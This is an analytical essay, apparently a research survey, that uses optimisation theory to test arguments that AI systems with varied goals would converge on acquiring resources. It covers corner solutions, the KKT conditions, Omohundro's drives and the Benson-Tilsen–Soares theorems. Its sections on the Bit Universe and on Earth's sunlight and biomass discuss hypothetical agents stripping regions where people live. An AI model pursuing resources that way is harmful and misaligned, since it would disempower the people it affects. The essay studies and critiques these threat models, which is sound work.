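# Do arguments for convergent AI resource acquisition survive nonconvex payoffs and corner solutions?

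## What is claimed about AI and resources, and how a best amount is found

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a means only for what it leads to. For example, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of computing digits of pi both need electricity and computers, so each has a reason to acquire more of them. Many writers on AI risk find this alarming because people need the same resources. If almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather them, a system with a harmless-sounding goal could still harm people.

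The idea goes back to two papers that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published in 2008, but later writers quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) first argues that intelligence and goals vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This makes a system's behaviour hard to predict, and Bostrom uses instrumental convergence to recover some predictability. He claims that having certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for many different final goals and in many different circumstances. He calls these things convergent instrumental values and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition.

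Some arguments for convergent resource acquisition use marginal reasoning that treats each extra unit of a resource as worth a little less than the one before, and the best amount as somewhere between none and all. Many payoffs don't follow this pattern. Ten units may complete a goal, or the first thousand may achieve nothing. With such goals, the best choice can be to take nothing, to take everything, or to specialise and trade for the rest, and it is unclear how much of the convergence claim still holds.

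### What counts as a resource

Bostrom's examples are physical: time, space, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), along with the computing power that an agent can build out of them. They suit the argument because, Bostrom argues, an agent with mature technology could convert them to serve almost any goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists computation, energy, information, money, tools and human cooperation, which is closer to the situation of present systems. A resource is anything an agent can use for many purposes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats resources as one contributor to an agent's power to achieve its goals, which is a broader concept.

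An agent can want resources without valuing them for their own sake. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses the economist's term "derived demand" for this, and gives the example of a system that maximises paperclips and therefore has a derived demand for zinc. A system that computes digits of pi may have no use for zinc. The convergence claim is therefore much safer for energy than for zinc, and safest for the broadest category, "resources" in general.

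The claim is also about which plans are best, not just which ones help. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a traveller who wants to get to San Francisco. Buying a $20,000 plane ticket is better than staying at home, but it isn't the best plan if someone else sells a ticket for $400. Showing that a category of strategies is convergent therefore means showing that, for most goals, no strategy outside it does better. According to the article, "acquire resources" probably passes this test because it is so general, whereas "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" probably fails. Even then, the claim holds only by default or for a majority of goals, and allows exceptions.

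### Worth having, worth pursuing, and how much

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the two halves of Bostrom's claim, that resources would be valuable for an agent to have and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. The first can be true without the second, which also depends on the drawbacks and risks of pursuing resources and on the alternatives. Only the second bears on what an agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws nearly the same distinction and adds that even if many agents would pursue resources, it doesn't follow that they would pursue them to any particular degree. Most people want money, for example, but few rob banks to get it. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would take enough resources to disempower humanity, and Thorstad thinks this much stronger claim needs its own argument.

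Bostrom's argument about the amount rests on how few resources expansion would require. A superintelligence without serious rivals that can build self-replicating space probes needs to build only one successful probe, and its copies go on to settle a large part of the observable universe. Even rather marginal benefits would then justify expanding. An agent that cared only about one small region of space could still use the surplus to run more calculations about how to arrange the region, or to build thicker defences around it. Bostrom grants that the returns might decline steeply, but holds that expansion could still continue indefinitely because each further unit also takes fewer resources to acquire. He accepts that investing anything in getting more may not be worthwhile for agents without such technology, or for latecomers who find the accessible resources already taken.

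In the strongest version of the convergence claim, the best amount of resources is the maximum available, but its author says the best amount is the minimum when conditions are bad. Both are corner solutions, whereas in the standard textbook case the best amount lies somewhere in between.

How much an agent should acquire is also a different question from how it should divide what it has. The two are easy to confuse because both answers use the word "marginal". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) treats them separately, describing a drive to acquire more resources and a drive towards efficiency, whose rule for dividing resources is to equalise their marginal contributions. A household can divide its income perfectly among food, rent and heating without having a view on whether to work longer hours. Acquisition comes first here because the convergence claim is mostly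 about it.

### Payoffs, margins and limits

Let $x$ be the amount of a resource that an agent acquires, anywhere from zero to an upper limit $X$. The limit might be a budget, a law, or all the matter within reach. The payoff function $B(x)$ gives the degree to which the agent achieves its goal when it uses the amount $x$. The cost $C(x)$ covers everything the agent gives up to get that amount, including time and risk, in the same units as the payoff. The problem is to

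$$\text{maximise } f(x) = B(x) - C(x) \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le x \le X.$$

The marginal return $B'(x)$ is the gain from one more small unit, and the marginal cost $C'(x)$ is the cost of that unit. A payoff is concave if its marginal return never rises as the amount grows. A straight line between any two points on a concave curve never passes above the curve.

A best choice strictly between zero and $X$ is an interior solution. It must satisfy the first-order condition that marginal return equals marginal cost. If the return were higher, the agent would do better by taking slightly more, and if it were lower, by taking slightly less. A best choice at zero or at $X$ is a corner solution, where the two need not be equal. At zero, a corner called abstention, the marginal return may be below the marginal cost because the agent cannot take less. At $X$, it may be above the marginal cost because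 the agent cannot take more.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, cover the interior and both corners at once. They attach a number, called a multiplier, to each limit: $\mu$ for the upper limit and $\nu$ for the lower one. For the problem above they are

$$B'(x) - C'(x) - \mu + \nu = 0,$$

$$\mu \ge 0, \quad \nu \ge 0, \quad 0 \le x \le X, \quad \mu\,(X - x) = 0, \quad \nu\,x = 0.$$

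The last two equations are the complementary slackness conditions. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so for each limit, either the agent has reached it or its multiplier is zero. Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, explains that shifting a binding limit changes the best choice, while a small shift in a slack limit does not, so it makes sense to give the slack limit a multiplier of zero. A multiplier measures how much the agent would gain, per unit, from a slight loosening of the limit.

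William Karush derived these conditions in his December 1939 master's thesis at the University of Chicago, which he did not publish. Kuhn and Tucker derived them independently and published them in *Nonlinear Programming* in 1951, where they also interpreted the multipliers as prices. According to Cottle's *William Karush and the KKT Theorem* (2012), Kuhn found a reference to the thesis in a 1974 economics monograph and wrote to Karush the following February to acknowledge that Karush had derived the conditions first. Karush replied that he had never thought of publishing the work at the time.

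### A worked example

Take $B(x) = 10 \ln(1 + x)$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, a constant cost of $c$ per unit, and a limit of $X = 9$. The marginal return is $10/(1+x)$, which falls from 10 when the agent holds none of the resource to 1 when it holds all nine units. Setting the marginal return equal to $c$ gives $x = 10/c - 1$, which is the best amount whenever it lies between 0 and 9.

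| Unit cost $c$ | Best amount | Multiplier $\nu$ (limit at 0) | Multiplier $\mu$ (limit at 9) | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8.09 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 18.53 |

At a cost of 2 per unit, the agent takes 4 units and would do slightly worse with 3 or 5. At a cost of 12, it takes none, because even the first small amount returns only 10 per unit. At a cost of 0.5, the formula gives 19 units, but only 9 exist, so the agent takes all 9. The last unit returns 1, and the difference between that return and the cost is the multiplier, 0.5. Raising the limit from 9 to 9.1 would therefore gain the agent about 0.05.

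The payoff function is the same in every row of the table. Price alone moves this agent from taking nothing to taking everything.

An agent's goal can change the best amount, just as the price can. If we replace the 10 with a number $k$ that reflects how useful the resource is for a particular goal, and hold the cost at 2, the best amount is $k/2 - 1$, within the limits. An agent with $k = 1$ takes nothing, an agent with $k = 10$ takes 4, and an agent with $k = 100$ would take 49 but is limited to nine. All three would be better off with a free unit, so Gallow's first claim, that resources are valuable to have, is true of all of them. His second claim, that resources are worth pursuing, is true only of the agents with $k = 10$ and $k = 100$. Thorstad's question about degree has a different answer for each agent.

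The example also supports Bostrom's remark about steeply declining returns. Without the limit, and with the cost per unit reduced to 0.001, the best amount is 9,999 units, and it grows without bound as the cost approaches zero. Diminishing returns ensure that this agent stops somewhere at any fixed cost above zero, but they do not by themselves put a ceiling on acquisition.

### Why concavity matters

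The KKT conditions are local, meaning they compare the chosen amount with amounts just above and just below it. In the logarithmic example, this is enough to find the overall best amount because of concavity.

A concave curve never rises above any of its tangent lines. Suppose $f$ is concave and $x^*$ satisfies the conditions. Then for every other amount $y$,

$$f(y) \le f(x^*) + f'(x^*)\,(y - x^*).$$

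If $x^*$ is interior, the slope $f'(x^*)$ is zero, so the last term is zero. If $x^*$ is zero, the slope is zero or negative and $y$ can only be larger, so the term is zero or negative. If $x^*$ is $X$, the slope is zero or positive and $y$ can only be smaller, so the term is again zero or negative. In each case $f(y) \le f(x^*)$, so no other amount does better. Kuhn and Tucker prove this for any number of variables when the objective and the limits are concave. Here the payoff minus the cost has to be concave, which is true if the payoff is concave and the price per unit is constant.

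Take concavity away and the guarantee goes with it. Let $B(x) = x^2$, so that each unit adds more than the one before, with a cost of 3 per unit and again a limit of 9. Three amounts satisfy the KKT conditions:

- At $x = 0$ the marginal return is 0 and the marginal cost is 3. A small purchase loses money, and the net payoff is 0.
- At $x = 1.5$ the marginal return is exactly 3, so the first-order condition holds. The net payoff is $-2.25$, the lowest anywhere in the range.
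- At $x = 9$ the marginal return is 18, well above the cost, and the net payoff is 54.

Only the third is the best amount overall. Acquiring nothing is a local best, because no amount up to 3 units does better. The amount at which marginal return equals marginal cost is the worst choice.

In a two-variable example from Osborne, the problem is to maximise $xy$ where $x$ and $y$ are not negative and add up to at most 6. The conditions hold at $(3, 3)$, where the value is 9, but also at $(0, 0)$, where the value is 0, the lowest possible. If $x$ is computer chips and $y$ is electricity, an agent with neither gains nothing from adding only chips or only electricity, so checking one resource at a time doesn't show that it would gain from adding both.

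The conditions are still useful in such cases. With simple limits like these and a smooth payoff, any best amount must satisfy them, so one can list the amounts that do and compare their payoffs to find the best. Osborne solves the example this way. Concavity is also a slightly stronger assumption than necessary. Osborne gives a version of the result for quasiconcave payoffs, which with a single resource means that the net payoff never rises again once it has started to fall. Satisfying the conditions is then enough to show that an amount is best, except where the slope is zero, because such a point might lie on a flat stretch on the way up.

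### Four shapes of payoff

Which of these cases applies depends mainly on the shape of the agent's payoff function. Four shapes cover most of the argument about AI and resources.

The logarithm above and the square root are both unbounded and concave. The marginal return keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the total grows past any given level. If resources are free, an agent with such a payoff always takes everything on offer.

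A bounded payoff has a ceiling, and it matters whether the agent can reach it. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (Rao, 2026), a mathematical study of how to divide practice time among skills, uses one payoff with a reachable ceiling and one without. In the first, skill rises linearly with practice $x$ until it reaches 1 at a threshold $\tau$, so the skill level is $\min(x/\tau, 1)$. This goal is satiable because the marginal return past $\tau$ is zero, so another unit of practice is not worth even a tiny price. In the second, the skill level is $1 - e^{-\beta x}$, where $\beta$ sets the speed of learning. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so more practice always adds some skill and is worth having if the price is low enough. Both functions are concave, so boundedness does not by itself make a problem nonconvex.

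Lumpy payoffs change only in jumps. For example, a half-built bridge carries no traffic. The marginal return is zero between jumps and undefined at each jump, so the KKT conditions cannot be applied at a jump. An agent has to compare whole alternatives to find the best amount. The same is true when the choices have gaps, as when an agent can have one data centre or two but not one and a third, and when a goal needs some minimum amount before anything happens.

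The squared term in the last example has increasing returns. If an agent's payoff has this shape throughout and the price per unit is constant, its best amount is never between zero and the limit. The agent takes the limit if it is high enough for gains on later units to cover the losses on the early ones, and otherwise takes nothing. In the example the agent breaks even at 3 units, so it would have taken nothing if the limit had been 2.

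Real payoffs mix these shapes. For example, $B(x) = 16x^2/(3 + x^2)$ has increasing returns up to one unit and diminishing returns after that, with a ceiling of 16. At a cost of 2 per unit, the best amount is 3, for a net payoff of 6. Zero also satisfies the KKT conditions, so an agent that tested only small steps from zero would stay there.

### Corners without nonconvexity

A problem is nonconvex when the payoff is not concave or the available choices have gaps. (The name comes from the convention of writing problems as minimisations, which turns a concave payoff upside down and makes it convex.) A nonconvex problem can still have its best amount in the interior, as the last example does. Corner solutions also occur in concave problems, including two of the three solutions in the logarithmic example. An argument that AI systems will take everything, or nothing, therefore does not need an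 unusual payoff function and may need only a price.

The same holds for dividing income between two goods. Osborne considers a buyer with income $I$ and the concave payoff $\sqrt{x} + y$, where $x$ costs $p$ per unit and $y$ costs 1. If $I = 1$ and $p = 1/2$, the buyer spends half of the income on one unit of $x$ and the other half on $y$. If $I = 1$ and $p$ is 1/4 or lower, the buyer spends all of the income on $x$.

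Rao gives the general rule for dividing a fixed total among uses when their payoffs are added together and each is strictly concave. Every use that receives a share has the same marginal return, and a use whose first unit would return no more than that receives nothing. Identical uses get equal shares. If the payoffs are instead strictly convex, so that returns always increase, the best plan is to specialise by giving everything to one use. For example, splitting ten units evenly between two uses with square-root payoffs gives 4.47, while putting them all into one gives 3.16. With squared payoffs, the even split gives 50 and the single use gives 100. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) contains the same contrast in a model of a robot that shares a resource between two people. The robot splits the resource equally if each person's options grow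 with it at a diminishing rate, but may concentrate it on one person if the relation between resource and options is far enough from concave.

The rule of equal marginal returns does not determine the total, since it holds just as well for ten units as for ten billion. But the best payoff an agent can get by dividing a total $T$ is also the payoff function it should use to choose $T$. With $n$ identical square-root uses, the best division yields $\sqrt{nT}$, and at a unit cost of $c$ the agent should acquire $n/(4c^2)$ units. At a cost of 0.1, that is 25 units for an agent with one use and 100 for an agent with four. The best total therefore grows with the number of uses, which is roughly Bostrom's point about mature technology.

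An agent can specialise completely and still acquire only a moderate amount of resources. Rao considers a learner for whom only the single best skill counts. This learner should put all the practice into one skill, however strongly returns diminish within each. An agent with that kind of goal, the square-root payoff and the cost of 0.1 also specialises completely, but it stops buying at 25 units.

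## Omohundro's two arguments: equal marginal returns, and more never hurts

Omohundro called his rule for dividing resources the resource balance principle, and he made a separate argument for acquiring them. The balance principle needs diminishing returns or another condition with the same effect. The acquisition argument needs only that extra resources never leave an agent worse off, which is true of payoffs of almost any shape. It therefore holds up much better under nonconvex payoffs than the balance principle does, although its conclusion is weaker than it first sounds.

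### Two programs in a fixed space

Omohundro's *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) gives the fullest derivation of the balance principle. It begins with the trade-off between a single program's size and its average running time. A programmer can compress the program, which makes it slower, or give it more space, for example to store the answers to common inputs. At the extreme, the program becomes an enormous lookup table that runs very fast. Omohundro plots the shortest possible running time at each size. He claims that the curve never rises, because extra size never hurts, and that it flattens out, because the benefit of extra size "generally" shrinks as the program grows.

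He then supposes that two programs share a fixed space $S$ and that the agent wants the lowest total running time. If the first program gets $s$ and the second gets $S - s$, the agent maximises

$$U(s) = -T_1(s) - T_2(S - s),$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the running times. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-T_1'(s) = -T_2'(S - s).$$

Each side is a marginal speedup, the time a program saves when it gets slightly more space. If one program's marginal speedup were larger, the agent could save time by moving space to it from the other.

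Suppose two programs take $4/s$ and $1/s$ seconds to run when given $s$ megabytes, and they share 9 megabytes. The marginal speedups are equal when the first program gets 6 megabytes and the second gets 3. Their total running time is then 1 second, compared with 1.11 seconds for an even split. Equalising marginal returns can therefore lead to very unequal shares.

Omohundro compares the result to a piston that settles where the gases on either side have equal pressure. The comparison also shows why diminishing returns matter. A gas loses pressure as it expands, so if the piston drifts to one side, the compressed gas pushes it back. If pressure rose with volume, any drift would send the piston all the way to one end.

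Omohundro extends the argument from program size to "any resource that we can allocate between subsystems", including working memory, compilation time, learning time and the effort spent proving theorems. He then applies it to hardware, the organs of the body, corporations, cities, ecosystems and language. He calls the principle universal in the abstract of a companion paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007).

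The talk gives no reason to expect diminishing returns in all these cases. It introduces the assumption with the word "generally", in a remark about program size. Some of the later examples also involve indivisible units, since a machine has a whole number of memory cards and a system either stores a theorem or doesn't. In such cases there may be no small unit to move from one use to another, and so no marginal return to equalise.

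### Ten units and two modules

Even without lumps, the principle can pick out the worst division. In the last section, dividing ten units evenly between two uses with squared payoffs gave 50, and putting them all into one gave 100. Suppose the two uses are modules of one system. If the first module gets $x$, the total is

$$x^2 + (10 - x)^2.$$

The derivative is $2x - 2(10 - x)$, which is zero at $x = 5$. Both modules then have a marginal return of 10, as the principle requires, but a split of 6 and 4 does better, with 52. When one module has everything, the marginal returns are 20 and 0. The second derivative is 4 everywhere, which is positive, so the equal split is a minimum.

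Returns like these can arise in ordinary tasks. A module that checks pairs of records for connections can check 45 pairs if it holds ten records. Two modules with five records each can check only 20 pairs in total.

The example contradicts Omohundro's principle but not his reason for it, which is that a system should move resources from parts with a low marginal return to parts with a high one. At a split of 5.1 and 4.9, the marginal returns are 10.2 and 9.8, so the system should move a little to the first module. That widens the gap, so it should keep going until all ten units are in one module. Under diminishing returns, the same procedure narrows the gap until the returns are equal. The sound rule is to keep moving resources towards the higher return until the returns are equal or there is nothing left to move, and with increasing returns that leads to specialisation.

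Increasing returns within each part don't always have this effect. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro illustrates the principle with the space that a body gives to the heart and the lungs. Suppose the body's payoff is $h^2 l^2$, where $h$ and $l$ are the sizes of the two organs and add up to 10. If we hold the lungs fixed, each addition to the heart brings more than the one before, and the same goes for the lungs. Yet the even split is best, yielding 625, while a split of 6 and 4 yields 576 and a body that is all heart yields nothing. Each organ's value depends on the size of the other, and this outweighs the increasing returns within each. The best split depends on how the total payoff changes as resources move from one part to the other, and here the total rises until the split is even and then falls. The principle is therefore safer for organs, or for the processor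 and memory of one computer, than for modules that work independently.

A system that divides resources wrongly can also acquire too few of them. Suppose the system with the two squared-return modules doesn't yet have the 10 units and can buy up to that many at a price of 7 each. If it follows the balance principle and plans to split them evenly, ten units are worth 50 and cost 70. Any smaller purchase would also cost more than it is worth, so the system buys nothing. If it plans to specialise, ten units are worth 100, so it buys all ten and gains 30.

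### More never hurts

Omohundro argues for resource acquisition in a few sentences near the end of the Stanford talk, well after the balance principle. He argues that a system with more money, energy or power can meet almost any goal better, so there is a strong drive to acquire resources. He doesn't set any derivative to zero or appeal to diminishing returns. The Singularity Summit talk, given the month before, also lists acquisition separately and puts the balance principle under the drive towards efficiency.

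The acquisition argument does share a premise with the derivation, that extra program size never hurts. The reason is that a program doesn't have to use all the space available. A larger program can be slower, for instance because it no longer fits in the processor's fast memory, but a smaller one can still run in the same space.

The same reasoning works for any resource that an agent can leave unused at no cost. Let $B(x)$ be the payoff from using the amount $x$, as before, and let $V(R)$ be the best payoff available to an agent that holds $R$:

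$$V(R) = \max_{0 \le x \le R} B(x).$$

An agent that holds more than $R$ can still do everything it could do with $R$, so $V$ never falls as $R$ grows, even if $B$ falls when the agent uses more. For example, if $B(x) = 6x - x^2$, using 5 units yields 5 and using 3 yields 9, so an agent with 5 units uses only 3. The same proof holds if $B$ is lumpy, bounded or increasingly steep.

This result is sturdy, but it shows only that extra resources leave an agent no worse off, and a drive to acquire resources requires that they leave it better off. *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of slides by Omohundro, contains an example in which they don't. An agent lives on a line with food at one end and electric shocks at the other, and its best strategy is always to move left. Extra computing power wouldn't hurt this agent, but it wouldn't help either, because following that one fixed instruction is already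 optimal.

The result also concerns resources an agent already holds, and the cost of getting more can make the best amount zero, as in the last section. The slides list "Rational systems will seek more resources" as a theorem, but it assumes that actions cost utility, and $V$ could be flat or rise too slowly to cover that cost. The slides' graphs of utility against computational resources, one for a simple environment and one for a complex environment, both mark a utility cost of resources.

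Omohundro's wording often allows for cases where more resources don't help. In the Summit talk, the drives apply to an agent "if its goals are improved by having more resources". In the 2013 essay, Omohundro writes that better outcomes can "usually" be achieved with more. Someone still has to show how often more resources help, and by how much.

### A model without derivatives

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, turned the second argument into theorems. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) divides the universe into regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At each time step, the agent chooses an action in each region and decides which of its finite set of resources to assign there. Some actions require certain resources in the region, and an action can use up resources, return them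 or produce new ones. Unassigned resources carry over to the next step.

The agent's payoff depends only on the final state of the universe and is the sum of its payoffs from the separate regions. The agent chooses a feasible strategy with the highest total payoff. Because every set is finite, there is always a best strategy. The payoffs don't have to be smooth or concave, so the model allows thresholds and increasing returns. The payoff from one region can't depend on the state of another, but regions can still affect each other through the resources they supply.

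The theorems concern a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that its payoff from that region is the same whatever happens there. People might live in such a region. Anything the agent does there is purely instrumental, so the model separates wanting resources from caring about the place they come from. The theorems use a few more terms:

- A null action produces no new resources.
- An action preserves resources if the agent gets back everything it put in, possibly with something extra.
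- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is not null. If it needs no resources to begin with, it is a free lunch.
- A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy for the other regions if it uses only resources that the strategy leaves idle.

By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to a region and has an optimal strategy with a compatible cheap lunch there, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in the region. The proof adds the cheap lunch to an optimal strategy that takes nothing from the region. The agent always has at least the resources it had before, so it can carry out the rest of the strategy unchanged. Because it doesn't care what happens in the region, the new strategy is exactly as good as the old one.

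Theorem 2 adds the condition that a compatible cheap lunch supplies the resources for a strategy with a payoff above $u$, the highest payoff the agent can get elsewhere without any resources from the region. Under this condition, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in the region.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. Let $\Delta u$ be the largest difference that the state of the region can make to its payoff. If the resources raise the payoff elsewhere above $u + \Delta u$, every optimal strategy again includes a non-null action in the region. Suppose $\Delta u$ is 3. If the region's resources would raise the payoff elsewhere from 10 to 14, the agent must take something. If they would raise it only to 12, the theorem doesn't apply, and whether the agent takes anything depends on what taking the resources does to the region. If the payoff elsewhere has a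 ceiling no higher than $u + \Delta u$, the theorem's condition can never hold.

### Taking something and taking everything

Under Theorem 1, the agent may take resources but doesn't have to. Suppose an agent's only goal is to have a machine running at the end, the machine needs ten batteries, and the agent already has ten. Another thousand are free to collect in a region to which the agent is indifferent. Collecting them and leaving them alone are both optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognise this, and conclude from Theorem 1 only that it may be very difficult to rule out that the agent will act in the region. But in their informal argument they go further, writing that the agent will take any action that increases its pool of resources unless its goal gives it a specific reason not to. The agent with ten batteries could leave the extra thousand alone without any such reason, because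 it has no reason to collect them either.

In practice, some small factor would break the tie. A spare battery is worth a little if one of the ten might fail, and collecting it takes a little effort. The model leaves out both, so we can't tell from it whether the agent would collect a spare.

If the agent has only nine batteries, Theorem 2 applies, and every optimal strategy collects at least one more. The theorem also applies if the agent has five. A sixth battery alone would gain the agent nothing, so a test of the marginal return would wrongly suggest stopping at five. The theorem compares complete strategies, including one that collects five more batteries and gets the machine running. This makes it better than marginal reasoning for lumpy goals.

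However, the theorem doesn't specify how much the agent takes. An agent with nine batteries can collect one or a thousand, and both strategies are optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say at the start that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", but Theorems 2 and 3 show only that an agent will take something. This is the gap Thorstad sees between pursuing resources and pursuing them to a catastrophic degree.

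Benson-Tilsen and Soares show "all" only in their example, the Bit Universe. Each region contains $m$ bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which turns a 0 or a 1 permanently into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip one bit in each region from 0 to 1 or back. Its payoff is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region. They prove that if region $h$ has zero weight and the other regions have positive weights and contain at least $m$ zeros, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in $h$, or all but one.

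Suppose there are two regions of six bits each. Two of the bits in $h$ are already X, which leaves four to burn. The second region has a weight of 1 and contains six zeros. Burning all four bits in $h$ lets the agent flip four of the zeros. The agent can then burn one of the last two zeros to flip the other, for a total payoff of 5. If it spares one bit in $h$, its payoff is at most 4.

The result depends on the requirement of at least $m$ zeros. If the second region has only two zeros, two units of energy bring the agent to its maximum payoff, and it gains nothing from burning the other two bits in $h$. Energy in the Bit Universe has a constant return until the zeros run out, and none after that. The agent strips the region because the example gives it more uses for energy than the region can supply. The theorems don't establish whether real goals have payoffs like this.

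The strength of another argument depends on the same question. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that Earth's land receives roughly $10^7$ joules of sunlight per square metre each day and holds about $10^8$ joules per square metre in biomass. They think it implausible that an agent without preferences about people would decide this energy wasn't worth taking. They add that the far greater energy in space doesn't change this, since the agent could take both. This is right if returns are constant. But with the payoff $10 \ln(1+x)$ from the last section, an agent that already has 9,999 units gains only about 0.001 from another. Having the energy in space would then make Earth's energy less worth taking, and a very small disadvantage to taking it could be enough to deter the agent.

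In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the first two theorems are unsurprising. An agent that doesn't care about a region will use it, just as Thorstad grinds coffee beans every morning. For agents that do care, he points out that the Bit Universe simply assumes a weight for each region. Designers could give the human region a large weight, and resources would then flow into it.

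The example contains a partial reply. When $h$ has a positive weight, however large, the agent leaves at most one 0 in it and turns the others into 1s or burns them. A large weight therefore protects people only if the agent's measure of a good state matches theirs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a match is unlikely, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad rightly answers that this claim goes well beyond what they prove. It may still be true, but a theorem about resources can't establish how hard it is to give an AI system the right goal.

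### Solar panels and other investments

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a "cheap lunch" as a plan that eventually recovers the resources it uses. Their example is solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and later generate at least that much. But their formal definition doesn't fit this example, because it requires every action in the plan to preserve resources, which means the agent must get back everything it put in at every step.

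Suppose an agent spends 100 units of energy on a panel that yields 10 units at each later step. The first action uses up those 100 units instead of preserving them, so the plan isn't a cheap lunch, even though the agent is well ahead after twenty steps. Using a bulldozer to clear a field would qualify if the agent got back both the intact bulldozer and its fuel. An ordinary purchase wouldn't, because the buyer gives up the money. In this model, having more means keeping everything one had and gaining something else, and most ways of getting resources involve giving something up.

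The proof of Theorem 1 depends on the agent having at least as much as before at every step, so it would fail if the definition only required the agent to get its resources back eventually. Suppose the agent's strategy elsewhere leaves 100 units of energy idle at the first step and needs them at the second, its only chance to launch a probe. The panel uses only idle energy, so it passes the compatibility test, but the energy won't be back in time for the launch.

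A simple repair is to require that the agent's other plans leave the invested resources idle until the investment has paid them back. The agent can then carry out those plans as before, and the argument for Theorem 1 holds. But the repaired theorem covers only agents that can spare the resources in the meantime. An agent that needs all its resources immediately has to weigh the investment against whatever it would postpone or give up. One could also treat the panel's whole life as a single time step, but this satisfies the definition only because the model can no longer represent the period when the energy is missing.

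Solar panels may still be a good investment, and an agent in the model can build them whenever the best strategy includes them, but the theorems don't show that it will build them. They cover only acquisitions that never leave the agent short of resources, which were already the easiest to justify.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits. They say that readers who find Omohundro's claims obvious will find the theorems trivial. They also note that their agent always finds the best strategy, however hard the search, which no real system can do, and that the agent is not part of the environment it acts on.

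### Which way the best amount moves

Economists have a more general way to reason without concavity, called monotone comparative statics. Comparative statics studies how the best choice changes when circumstances change. The traditional method differentiates the first-order condition, so it needs a smooth problem and an interior solution. Monotone comparative statics, which Donald Topkis began to develop in the 1960s, needs neither.

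Suppose an agent maximises $t\,B(x) - c\,x$, where $t$ measures how much it cares about the goal and $c$ is the price of a unit. Take any two amounts, $x$ and a larger one $x'$. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes the net payoff by

$$t\,[B(x') - B(x)] - c\,(x' - x).$$

If more never hurts, $B(x') - B(x)$ is zero or positive, so a higher $t$ never makes the larger amount less attractive relative to the smaller one. This property of the payoff is called increasing differences, and here it follows from the same premise as Omohundro's acquisition argument. It implies that the best amount never falls as $t$ rises, leaving aside ties. A lower price $c$ always makes the larger amount relatively more attractive, whatever the shape of $B$, so the result for price doesn't need that premise.

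The table gives the best amount at several prices for four payoffs, with a limit of 9 units and $t = 1$. Only the first payoff is concave.

| Price per unit | $10\ln(1+x)$ | $x^2$ | $16x^2/(3+x^2)$ | 20 if $x \ge 5$, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 9 | 2.40 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 5.40 | 5 |

As the price falls, the amount never decreases in any column. It rises gradually in the first, jumps once in the second and fourth, and does both in the third. The theory gets the direction right for all four payoffs, but it doesn't predict whether the amount will change or by how much.

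The method also works for the two modules with squared returns. If the first module becomes $t$ times as productive, the total is $t x^2 + (10 - x)^2$. The best share for the first module is zero when $t$ is below 1 and ten when $t$ is above 1. At exactly 1, giving everything to either module is equally good. The balance principle gives the wrong division here, but monotone comparative statics correctly predicts that a module never loses resources by becoming more productive.

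In *Monotone Comparative Statics*, Milgrom and Shannon (1994) found a necessary and sufficient condition for best choices to move in one direction as $t$ rises. A central part of it is the single-crossing property, which is weaker than increasing differences. If the larger of two amounts is at least as good as the smaller at one value of $t$, it must be at least as good at every higher value, and if it is strictly better, it must stay strictly better. *Comparative Statics for the Subjective* (2025) calls their paper arguably the modern foundation of the field.

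When an agent chooses several resources at once, the condition also requires, roughly, that more of one resource never makes another less useful. Chips and electricity meet this requirement, so cheaper chips lead an agent to buy more of both. But solar power and gas are substitutes, so cheaper solar panels may lead it to buy less gas. This is one reason the convergence claim is safer for resources in general than for any particular one.

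Predicting that the best amount will strictly increase requires stronger assumptions. Edlin and Shannon (1998), in *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics*, use a stronger version of single crossing, stated in terms of derivatives, and argue from first-order conditions. In the third column of the table, the best amount at a price of 3 is 2.40, where the marginal return equals the price. When the price drops to 2, the marginal return at 2.40 is above it, so buying slightly more is an improvement and 2.40 is no longer the best amount. The best amount can't have fallen either, so it must have risen. Using the first-order condition this way is sound even in a nonconvex problem, because it only has to rule out the old amount, not identify the new one. The argument fails in the last column, where the payoff jumps at 5, and in the second, where the agent is already at the limit.

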